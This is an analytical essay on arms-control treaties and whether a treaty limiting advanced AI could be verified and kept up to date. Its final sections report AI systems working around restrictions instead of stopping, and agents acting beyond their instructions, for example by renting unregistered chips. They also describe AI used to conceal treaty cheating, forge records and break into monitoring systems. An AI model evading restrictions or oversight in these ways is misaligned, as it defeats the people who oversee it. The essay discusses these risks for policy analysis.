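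Treaties in general do worse. In a 2022 review in the journal PNAS, Steven Hoffman and colleagues examined 224 studies of treaty effects, pooled the results of the 82 better ones, and concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed any potential to make the other kinds of treaty more effective. The Paris climate agreement, which has no penalties, is consistent with this. Finke reports that 57 of its 194 parties had submitted new emissions plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

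An average across human rights, shipping and environmental treaties is a poor guide to any single treaty, especially the NPT, which has inspectors backed by the Security Council. The finding about enforcement is the useful part for AI. The 1987 Montreal Protocol banned its members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, so a state that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. An AI treaty could restrict trade in chips in the same way, as long as the states that make them were members.

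### When cheating doesn't pay

A government that would like to cheat has reason not to if the expected punishment is greater than the gain:

p × C > G

Here p is the probability that others detect the breach, C is what the punishment would cost the cheat, and G is what the cheat would gain. The punishment also has to arrive before the weapon does:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

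Invented numbers can illustrate the two conditions. Suppose a government values a bomb at 100 units, inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, and sanctions would do it 300 units of harm. The expected harm is 150, more than the 100 it would gain, so the government complies. If a powerful friend gets the sanctions halved, the expected harm falls to 75 and the government gains by cheating, even though its chance of being caught hasn't changed. Detection can also come too late. Suppose inspectors need three months to notice cheating and other states need another six to agree on a response. If the government needs twelve months to build a bomb, that leaves three months to act. If it has already stockpiled highly enriched uranium and needs only one month, it will have the bomb before inspectors notice.

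Suppose two governments have agreed to limit the training of new AI models. One of them values a lead of a few months at 100 units. If it cheats, it has an 80 per cent chance of being caught, because very large data centres are hard to hide. It would then be cut off from chips, a loss it values at 200. The expected penalty is 160, more than the gain, so the limit holds. But if its leaders come to believe that the first superintelligence would bring permanent military dominance, they may put the gain at 2,000. Even certain detection would then mean a penalty of only 200, so better inspection could not deter them. A state that did achieve such dominance might also never face the penalty.

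If other states can stop the project before it finishes, a cheat that they catch also loses the gain, so the condition for deterrence becomes p × C > (1 − p) × G. With the same figures, a 91 per cent chance of detection is just enough. Catching a cheat early therefore deters far more than punishing it afterwards, but AI leaves little time to do so. If a government expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100 chips, other states would know the same day, but within about twelve days the site could do a hundred times the training that Scher and colleagues would permit, and sanctions have never worked that fast.

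Advanced AI therefore changes the gain from cheating most, and breakout time second most. Neither change is certain. If leads in AI turn out to be brief and modest, ordinary penalties could be enough to deter cheating.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The IAEA's chemists could tell from decay products in their samples that it had done so several times over several years. American satellite pictures pointed to two hidden waste sites. When the agency demanded to see them in early 1993, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, then suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

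In 1994 North Korea unloaded enough fuel from its reactor to yield plutonium for several bombs. The Clinton administration considered an air strike, but North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. The two governments instead made a deal that froze the plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted until late 2002, when it collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced its withdrawal again, arguing that only one day of its earlier notice period remained. Many parties have never recognised the withdrawal as valid, according to Finke. The IAEA reported the case to the Security Council within weeks, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea had tested its first bomb.

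Inspectors had found the first discrepancy fourteen years before North Korea's first nuclear test, so detection was not the problem. China feared that North Korea would collapse, while South Korea and the United States feared a war. No penalty that all three would accept was large enough to outweigh the bomb's value to North Korea.

### Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the American government's count. The United States threatened air strikes, and the threat led Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, which years of diplomacy had not achieved. Syria joined under a plan drawn up by the United States and Russia, and by the following June ships had carried away the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared.

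The threat then faded, and Russia protected the Syrian government in the Security Council. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over earlier chemical attacks. In April sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. American missiles hit the airbase involved but did not end the chemical attacks. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for the sarin attack, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that autumn. The other members of the CWC bypassed the Council by giving the OPCW authority to name those responsible in 2018 and suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Assad's government outlasted both measures. The OPCW gained access to undeclared bombs only because rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. It verified the destruction of those bombs in August 2026.

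The veto matters for AI because the states most likely to build the most powerful systems include the United States and China. Both have a veto, so neither would need another state to protect it.

### Iran

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for some ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if enriched further. No state without nuclear weapons had a civilian need for such a stock. On 12 June the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, all under IAEA inspection. Iran's parliament responded with a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and UN sanctions returned in September.

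The attacks seriously damaged the enrichment plants, but the inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium, which matters most for a bomb. Before June the world knew how much enriched uranium Iran had and where it was, but after the attacks nobody outside Iran could be sure.

Hardliners in Iran want to leave the NPT, though in November 2026 the government still said it was keeping its commitments. The hardliners can point out that membership did not protect Iran's inspected sites from attack, and that North Korea, which left the treaty and built a bomb, has not had its sites attacked. But the treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which would give Iran's enemies time to strike before it left. That risk seems to be keeping Iran in the treaty for now, and it is a much weaker reason to stay than the original bargain.

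### New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without either country having withdrawn from it. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. It came into force in February 2011 for ten years and allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. By the time the treaty expired, Russia had been refusing inspections for more than three years. President Putin had offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but the two governments had made no formal agreement to do so.

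Both governments still feared nuclear war, but they had stopped treating arms control as separate from their other disagreements. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face the same danger from disputes over Taiwan or trade.

### Does racing make sense?

Nobody knows yet how large the gain from winning an AI race would be. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if the gain is as large as advocates of a race believe, racing defeats its own purpose. Like the advocates, they assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They draw three consequences from these assumptions.

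A nuclear-armed rival that expected to end up at the winner's mercy might attack the project's data centres before the project was finished. A system able to overcome a superpower's armed forces could also overcome its makers if they lost control of it, and the sudden leap in ability that a decisive advantage requires would leave them little time to test it. Even if everything went to plan, the few people in charge of the system would also have power over their own country, which conflicts with the aim of defending democracy.

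Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, with country A's payoff first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

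If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, then on average holding back is worth 10q to A, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is more than 1/9. With these payoffs, A could keep to an agreement even while fairly suspicious of B, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still work.

The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 that a country gets for racing alone. If it were 8, A would need to be more than one-third sure of B. If it were 12, A would race no matter what B did, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. The three dangers are reasons to think the payoff is low, but they deter only leaders who believe in them. An official who is confident that engineers can control the system, and that the rival will not dare to attack, will put the payoff much higher. Katzke and Futerman themselves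 give the example of a government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance of disaster or defeat if it lets its rival race alone. That government will build the system.

Katzke and Futerman also have to explain why arms control is rare if arms races are so wasteful. Their answer, borrowed from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, is that inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating often reveal military secrets too. According to related work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, this problem is worst for a technology whose civilian and military versions look alike and which is already used throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI in general fits that description very well. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be different, because it would need the largest data centres and nothing would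 depend on it yet. That was reasonable in 2024, but it is harder to maintain now that companies build such data centres for commercial reasons and put each new model straight into use. States could arrive at superintelligence through ordinary competition, without any government having decided to race for it.

Finke recounts that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they favoured a slower pace of AI development, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. If they meant it, they face a trust dilemma too.

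### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the same prediction, that rivals would attack a project aimed at dominance, but they see the threat of attack as a source of stability. They have little faith in a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, and they argue that states will break treaties not backed by the threat of force. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which no state would make a bid for superintelligence because it would expect others to wreck the attempt.

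A state could act against a rival's AI project in escalating steps. It could start by spying on the project's internal messages, then corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often, in ways that might pass for ordinary bugs. After that it could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally missile strikes. A government could bury its data centres, but that would take three to five times as long as building them on the surface and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff already exists and that states should now stabilise it by making clear what they would attack and when, keeping data centres away from cities, and letting rivals inspect them so that nobody bombs one that only runs a harmless chatbot service.

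Sabotage addresses the weak points of an AI treaty more directly than sanctions do. It could happen within days, and it would take away what a state gained by cheating as well as punishing the state. It also doesn't depend on a state having signed the treaty.

Deterrence by sabotage requires both sides to agree on what deserves an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a training run that might lead to superintelligence looks much like one that will produce a better coding assistant. A government that waited for clear evidence could act too late, but attacking without it could start a war over nothing. The record against Iran is also discouraging. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues offer as a model, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges and set the programme back, but Iran went on to build more and better ones. The bombing in 2025 did greater damage but left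 inspectors unable to monitor the uranium. China and the United States could both retaliate in ways that Iran could not, which makes a threat to bomb their data centres less believable. Sabotage might work as a last resort to back up an agreement that includes inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this combination, since they want states to use the threat to demand inspections.

### An NPT for AI?

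Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a bargain for AI that they call NPT+. A few leading states would keep the most advanced technology, prevent its spread and agree among themselves on how to use it. In return, they would give everyone else access to its benefits. For example, a hospital in a poorer country could use a powerful model over the internet without holding a copy.

Such a bargain is easier to reach than a limit on the leading states, because it protects their position. It also tempts fewer states to cheat, since the tenth country to get a weapon upsets the balance of power much less than the first. Emery-Xu and colleagues see three problems that could weaken it. The excluded states would resent what they had to give up, and companies in the privileged states would want to sell to them. Powerful states might overlook violations by their friends. And AI, apart from the chips, is harder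 to monitor than nuclear material.

The first of these looks the most serious in 2026. Chinese companies give away models that are only months behind the best, and Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports that China's open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times. States that can download a good model for free will not promise much in exchange for supervised access to a somewhat better one.

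NPT+ would also do little about a race between the states inside the club. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that it could be enough if the danger levels off, as it did with nuclear arsenals, where more warheads added little once each superpower could survive a first strike and hit back. If every improvement in AI keeps bringing a further advantage, the leading states would have to limit themselves, and they find no clear case of major powers doing so for an important military technology that had no substitute. They do not count the BWC, because nuclear weapons were a substitute for biological ones. British analysts at the time thought biological weapons would add a "negligible" deterrent to the hydrogen bomb.

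The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a partial exception. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up most of their defences against each other's missiles, a technology both wanted, because they feared these defences would set off a larger race in offensive weapons. The United States left the treaty in 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the American government had come to worry more about missiles from smaller states. The example suggests that great powers can restrain themselves for a few decades out of self-interest, as long as their view of that interest does not change.

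### How an agreement should end

States are more willing to join an agreement if they can see a way out of it. Finke surveyed eight treaties or groups of treaties, from the Washington naval treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found that none specified conditions under which its limits would end because they had achieved their purpose. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied member may leave.

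Finke proposes a five-year limit on training compute. Meanwhile, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it safely, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and upheaval in society. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it expire. A member could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained the chips to compete, the members would have time to respond before it could use them.

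This protects members against outsiders much better than it protects them against one another. A government that gives notice already has its data centres, and on the day it leaves it could begin a training run that takes less than two weeks. The others would spend the four months preparing their own runs. Finke acknowledges that a fixed end date has a similar weakness, because developers who expect the limit to lapse will use the final year to get ready. New START also shows that an expiry date does little to make two hostile governments negotiate a replacement. Even so, an agreement with an exit may be the only kind available, and Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause only if no country outside the agreement could realistically catch up.

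### What Washington and Beijing say

The American government has rejected international control of AI in principle. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said at the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Axios (2025) pointed out that the country might therefore take no part in any global agreement on handling an AI disaster. Kratsios repeated the position in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

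China takes nearly the opposite position in public. In July 2026 President Xi announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members and called for the UN to have an important role. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning system. These offers resemble the NPT's promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology, but Xinhua's account mentions no limit on what China may build.

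The US and China nevertheless talk to each other directly, and held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The trade bodies they set up at a Beijing summit in May 2026 appeared not to cover AI or advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. By September they had held new talks on AI, which *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts with Trump's public rejection of limits on AI. At the White House that month, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They did agree on a channel for handling AI incidents, CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House added that both would now call AI "super intelligence", which could make it harder to draft a ban on superintelligence that leaves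 ordinary AI alone.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent also insisted that American companies must keep their lead, and the Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips that same week.

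Both promises are easy to make. No general wants a machine to start a war without orders, and an incident channel doesn't commit anyone to building less. The United States and the Soviet Union also began with an easy step, a hotline in 1963, and signed the NPT five years later, but they had been through the Cuban missile crisis the year before the hotline. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. So far Washington has treated that lead as something to protect, and an agreement to limit training would mean giving it up in exchange for safety. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs as the main unfinished business.

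## How fast treaties change, and how fast AI does

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, they would have to keep revising the limit, because researchers keep finding ways to train more capable models on the same hardware. Such revisions can take a long time, as the nuclear and biological weapons treaties show.

### Amending the text

The parties to the NPT have not amended it since it opened for signature in 1968. Under Article VIII of the text published by UNODA, a third of the parties can call a conference to consider an amendment. A majority of all parties must then approve it, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every other party that sits on the IAEA's 35-member board when the proposal circulates. The amendment takes effect only after these same governments ratify it, so more than thirty governments can each veto it at two stages. Even then, it binds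 only the states that ratify it. Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* concludes that this process effectively blocks any change without a clear consensus.

Governments also have reason not to try to amend a treaty, since reopening one article would invite demands to reopen the others. When inspectors needed wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, states put those powers in a separate agreement, the Additional Protocol, rather than amending the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

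The BWC's amendment rule is much easier to meet. An amendment takes effect once a majority of parties accept it, and it binds those that do, so no single government can block it. Yet the parties have never amended the BWC either. In 1996 Iran proposed adding an explicit ban on using biological weapons, which the text lacks. The other parties instead declared that the existing ban already covered use.

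Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out two procedures for changing the treaty. A majority of all members must vote for a change to the main text, with none against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Changes to the lists of chemicals, and to most other technical rules, follow a simpler procedure. The head of the OPCW has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the executive council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the next yearly conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. Approved changes normally take effect 180 days after the OPCW notifies members.

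### Twenty-seven months for a nerve agent

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia. They used a Novichok, one of a group of Soviet-developed nerve agents that were not on any of the CWC's lists. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June led to a death. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) give most of the dates for the events that followed.

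| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in Salisbury | 4 March 2018 | |
| OPCW confirms the identity of the chemical | 12 April 2018 | 39 |
| United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose listing | 16 October 2018 | 187 |
| Executive council recommends it | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Russia objects | 9 April 2019 | 85 |
| Conference adopts it | 27 November 2019 | 232 |
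| OPCW notifies members | 10 December 2019 | 13 |
| Listing takes effect | 7 June 2020 | 180 |

The whole process took 826 days, including the 39 that chemists took to identify the poison. Without any objections, the listing could have taken effect around October 2019, about eight months earlier.

Part of the dispute was about chemistry. CBW Events' *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019) explains that Russia had made a rival proposal to add five families of chemicals, and that many delegations accepted four but doubted whether the fifth met the criteria. The council did not adopt the Russian proposal, and Burundi objected to that decision on the same day that Russia objected to the council's decision on the other proposal. Russia then revised its fifth family, and the conference adopted both proposals. These were the first additions to the lists since the treaty came into force in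 1997, according to Chemistry World.

Governments could have started much sooner. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Soviet programme, revealed its existence in 1992 and published formulas in a book in 2008. Governments had some reason to stay quiet, since a public list also shows would-be poisoners what to make. But most of the delay, before and after the attack, came from governments' reluctance to act rather than a lack of knowledge.

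The delay did limited harm, because the CWC's general ban already covered Novichoks and only the routine reporting and inspection of them had to wait. But the new entries were soon out of date. In August 2020, two months after they took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a related nerve agent that was still not on the lists.

### Three failed review conferences

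The NPT's review conferences are the closest thing it has to a regular update, though they do not change the treaty's text. *The Evolution of NPT Review Conference Final Documents, 1975–2000* (Stoiber, 2003) records that three of the first six conferences (1975, 1985 and 2000) agreed on a final declaration. The 2010 conference also agreed on a document, but no later conference has.

The consensus rule that people often blame is only a custom. Under the draft rules in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), delegates must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, the president must wait 48 hours before they can vote. A measure then passes with two-thirds of those voting, as long as they are also a majority of the states taking part. Delegates avoid voting because a closing document has no legal force, and a government that has lost the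 vote can ignore it. Members of the CWC did vote in June 2018, when they gave the OPCW authority to say who had used chemical weapons. CBW Events reports that they could not then agree on the budget by consensus, and that their review conference that November ended without an agreed report.

The 2015 NPT Review Conference failed over a plan for a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The draft would have required a conference on the zone by March 2016, according to United Nations University. The United States, supported by Britain and Canada, objected to what it called an "arbitrary deadline" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Dominated by Nuclear Disarmament Debates, the NPT Review Conference Fails*, 2015). At the 2022 conference, Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February, refused to accept references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear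 power plant.

The president of the 2026 conference, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, tried to avoid a third failure by starting early. He circulated a first draft on 6 May, in the second of four weeks, whereas delegates in 2022 had waited until the last week for one (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Clock Ticks Down*). Delegates in 2026 responded with a large number of amendments. When Viet took them through the second revision paragraph by paragraph, they did not finish even the preamble in two full sessions. Each government cared intensely about a few passages, and discussing paragraphs one at a time gave it no chance to trade one for another.

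Viet then cut the text from 93 operative paragraphs in the second revision to 45 in the third, which Viet circulated the day before the conference ended. The final version still recalled the duty to negotiate disarmament and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but it no longer called for a successor to New START or for promises not to use nuclear weapons first. In *One Day To Go*, Elbahtimy (2026) considers the most concrete remaining proposal to be a session for each of the five nuclear powers to answer questions about its national report, with UN staff collecting the questions in advance.

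The third revision removed the references to AI and to human control over nuclear weapons. InDepthNews (2026) reports that only Russia had opposed the earlier wording on AI. That wording concerned AI in the command of nuclear forces and would not have limited AI development. The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) still counts the outcome as a failure to address the link between AI and nuclear weapons.

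Agreement finally broke down over a sentence that ruled out nuclear weapons for Iran forever. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. Viet did not put the document to a decision. On the last day, the United States proposed separately adopting the part about improving review conferences. According to the United Nations, Japan supported this but Russia and China did not, so the parties did not reform the review process either.

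Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that all three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Sethi and Samudra (2026) blame rifts among the parties that have widened for decades. The history of the 2026 draft supports them, because Viet had to remove most of its substance on disarmament before Iran became the last obstacle, and also mentioned difficulties with other sections. A conference without regional issues might have produced a document, but it probably would have committed the parties to little.

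All three conferences failed because the governments that objected would not concede a point to a rival, even for a treaty they all said they supported. Delegates understood the disputed sentences, so better foresight would not have produced agreement. The next conference is due in 2031, 21 years after the last one that produced an agreed document.

### AI over the same months

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent succeeded at 2.5 per cent of the projects. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2. The CWC's members took about as long to get from the first Novichok proposal to a decision.

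Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation, was faster still. In March 2026, a month before the NPT delegates met in New York, people could solve all of its environments but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

Neither score measures danger, and test results often rise quickly once models begin to make progress. A treaty doesn't need an amendment whenever a model improves, but a rule that depends on what AI systems can do, or on how much computing they need to do it, could be badly wrong before its first review.

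### A fixed compute threshold

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above a threshold amount of computing. If better algorithms make each operation k times as useful every year, then after n years a run at the threshold can do what would have taken k^n times as much computing at the start. If k = 3 and the treaty is reviewed every five years, that factor reaches 3^5, or 243, between reviews. The unchanged text would then permit systems far above the limit its drafters intended.

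The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 FLOP but lets anyone use up to 10^22 FLOP without permission. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year (k = 3), they will make up this 100-fold difference in about 4.2 years. After that, people could lawfully train, without inspection, a model as capable as one that was illegal when the agreement began.

Estimates of k vary a lot. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) examined more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table shows what each figure would mean for a fixed threshold.

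| Computing needed halves every | k | Gain after five years | Time until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 20 times | 7.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 180 times | 4.4 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 4,100 times | 2.8 years |

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues dispute how to read such estimates. They found that much of the gain came from changes that help large training runs far more than small ones, such as the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, progress would be slower under a fixed limit on computing than at companies that keep using more of it. Progress could also be faster than Ho and colleagues estimated, because their data end in 2023, before AI did much of the research, and they measured performance by how well a model predicts text, which misses later improvements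 in how models reason and use tools. A single value of k is therefore a simplification, and drafters who relied on one could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more within five years.

Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their proposed limit to become more capable, "potentially much more", even before the agreement takes effect. They would ban research into more efficient training, partly to keep k close to 1. They would also let the parties change the thresholds later.

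Working out where to set a new threshold is a cognitive problem, because nobody knows k or how much computing makes training dangerous. Getting members to accept the threshold is a motivational problem, and it is harder than getting them to agree to list a nerve agent, because hardly any company wanted to sell Novichoks, whereas a lower compute threshold would outlaw work that companies had been doing legally.

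### Faster ways to update

A ban based on purpose needs the least updating. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans toxic chemicals intended for use as weapons, so it covered Novichoks before they were added to its schedules. But a treaty on AI racing or loss of control would need something like a threshold, which would have to be updated more often.

Members of a treaty can agree in advance to accept new thresholds even if they are outvoted. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals lets its parties tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, with majorities among both richer and poorer countries. The new limits bind all parties about six months later, including those that voted against them, without ratification. In 1987 the parties planned to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals covered, by the end of the century. By 1992 they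 had agreed that richer countries would stop producing almost all CFCs by 1996. It helped that chemical companies had found substitutes they could sell.

Scher and colleagues instead require only a few governments to approve a change. Changes would be quick when the United States and China agreed, but either country could block them. Alternatively, a treaty could lower its threshold automatically every year unless the members voted to keep it, so a deadlock would make the rule stricter. This would not work indefinitely, because inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. With k = 3, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in five years. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unregistered, could perform that much computation in about three days.

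Governments can also move quickly after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days while the fallout spread across Europe. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. It came into force on 27 October.

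That convention required little of governments beyond a prompt warning, and the IAEA had already published guidelines on the subject in 1985. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which deals with how states run their reactors, until June 1994, and it came into force in October 1996. An emergency can evidently make governments willing to act within months, but it does not give negotiators the technical rules they lack. Scher and colleagues wrote out their agreement in full partly so that leaders would have a text ready if they became alarmed enough to want one.

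## Whether a treaty can hold against AI that outthinks its authors

Even a treaty that governments revised every month would bind only governments. States keep agreements largely because of what other states might do. If one stops admitting inspectors, its rival can do the same. A government that cheats will find the next agreement harder to get, and it may face sanctions or air strikes. An AI system is not a party to any treaty. It has no trade for sanctions to cut off, and it would care about its reputation only if its training had made it care. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, points out that the whole system of international security is built on the assumption that people control the most dangerous weapons. AI systems already sometimes work around restrictions instead of stopping, as Anthropic reported of its own models in *Investigating unintended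 model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026).

How much it matters that an AI can outthink the people who wrote a treaty depends on whom the treaty has to restrain. If the treaty is meant to stop people from building a dangerous system, inspectors only have to outthink other people. If governments use AI to cheat, inspectors have to outthink people with very capable AI assistants. If a superintelligence already exists, the treaty has to restrain the system itself.

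### Stopping people from building it

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is meant for the time before a superintelligence exists. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce one, its first article also bans work that materially advances towards it. Drafters can set a limit well short of the danger without knowing where it begins.

Until somebody crosses that line, anyone who might break the treaty is human and needs chips and electricity. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that other countries would notice a violation. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available satellite pictures to follow the construction of a large AI data centre in the United Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025. Nobody was trying to hide that site, so this shows only that outsiders can track a data centre built openly. Such tracking is still a useful check on a government's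 declarations, and it can be done without understanding what the computers inside are doing.

The cognitive half of the argument from human limits is therefore weakest here, although people might still set the limit too high.

This advantage may not last. Miotti expects algorithms to improve and chips to become smaller and more efficient, and thinks that within a few years a superintelligence might need so little hardware that nobody could monitor its construction. Terrorists and other small groups might then be able to build one. A ban has to come into force while the work still needs an industrial site. If governments delay because they lack the motivation to act, inspectors could lose the ability to detect the work.

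Miotti is optimistic about motivation because no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own security forces. That is true, but a government will act on this only if it doubts that its engineers can keep control of the technology. A ban does have varied supporters, who in autumn 2025 included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have also called for binding limits, but none of these people negotiates for the United States or China.

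### When governments cheat with AI's help

Several of the worst treaty violations came to light because people such as Vladimir Pasechnik and the Sverdlovsk pathologists talked or kept evidence. A government that gives secret work to AI agents needs fewer people who might do the same.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, calls agents that obey their government and disregard the law "henchmen" and argues that they would make cheating on treaties easier. Many treaties forbid things that most officials and soldiers would rather not do, but a henchman would have no such reluctance. It would be less likely to go to the newspapers, and foreign sanctions, a trial or a ruined career would not deter it. It might also be better at concealing what it had done and for whom. The article cites experiments in which people behaved less honestly when they delegated a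 task to a machine, and the machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

Even an AI of ordinary ability would deprive inspectors of one of their best sources, insiders who object or defect, if it replaced those people and never did either itself.

AI agents working for a government could also break a treaty without being told to. Suppose a ministry tells an agent to keep a computing project on schedule, and the agent rents unregistered chips abroad because that is the quickest way. Other governments would find it hard to tell this from deliberate cheating and might assume it was deliberate. Even if the ministry's government had meant to comply, it would be unable to prove it.

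An AI could also look for loopholes in a treaty's wording. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions a study in which models could not yet reliably find hidden weaknesses in legal frameworks, but it would be unwise to count on that lasting. A ban based on purpose would leave fewer loopholes than a list of banned items.

AI would also make it easier to produce the consistent cover story that a secret biological laboratory needs, because it could write years of matching laboratory notebooks in an afternoon. This would seriously weaken verification but not defeat it. In the earlier invented example, four independent measures together had about a 76 per cent chance of exposing a weapons laboratory. If flawless paperwork made two of them useless, the chance would fall to about 51 per cent.

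Physical evidence, such as a shortage of plutonium in a store, is more reliable. But much of it reaches inspectors through cameras, electronic seals and computers, and AI is now very good at breaking into computers. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency, General Joshua Rudd, as confirming that Anthropic's Mythos model got into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. A government with such a tool might alter a camera's recording instead of evading the camera.

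Inspectors could respond by carrying more samples by hand, recounting the stock in person and comparing readings from instruments that share no network. They would not need to be cleverer than the AI to do this, but governments would have to allow and pay for the extra visits and staff.

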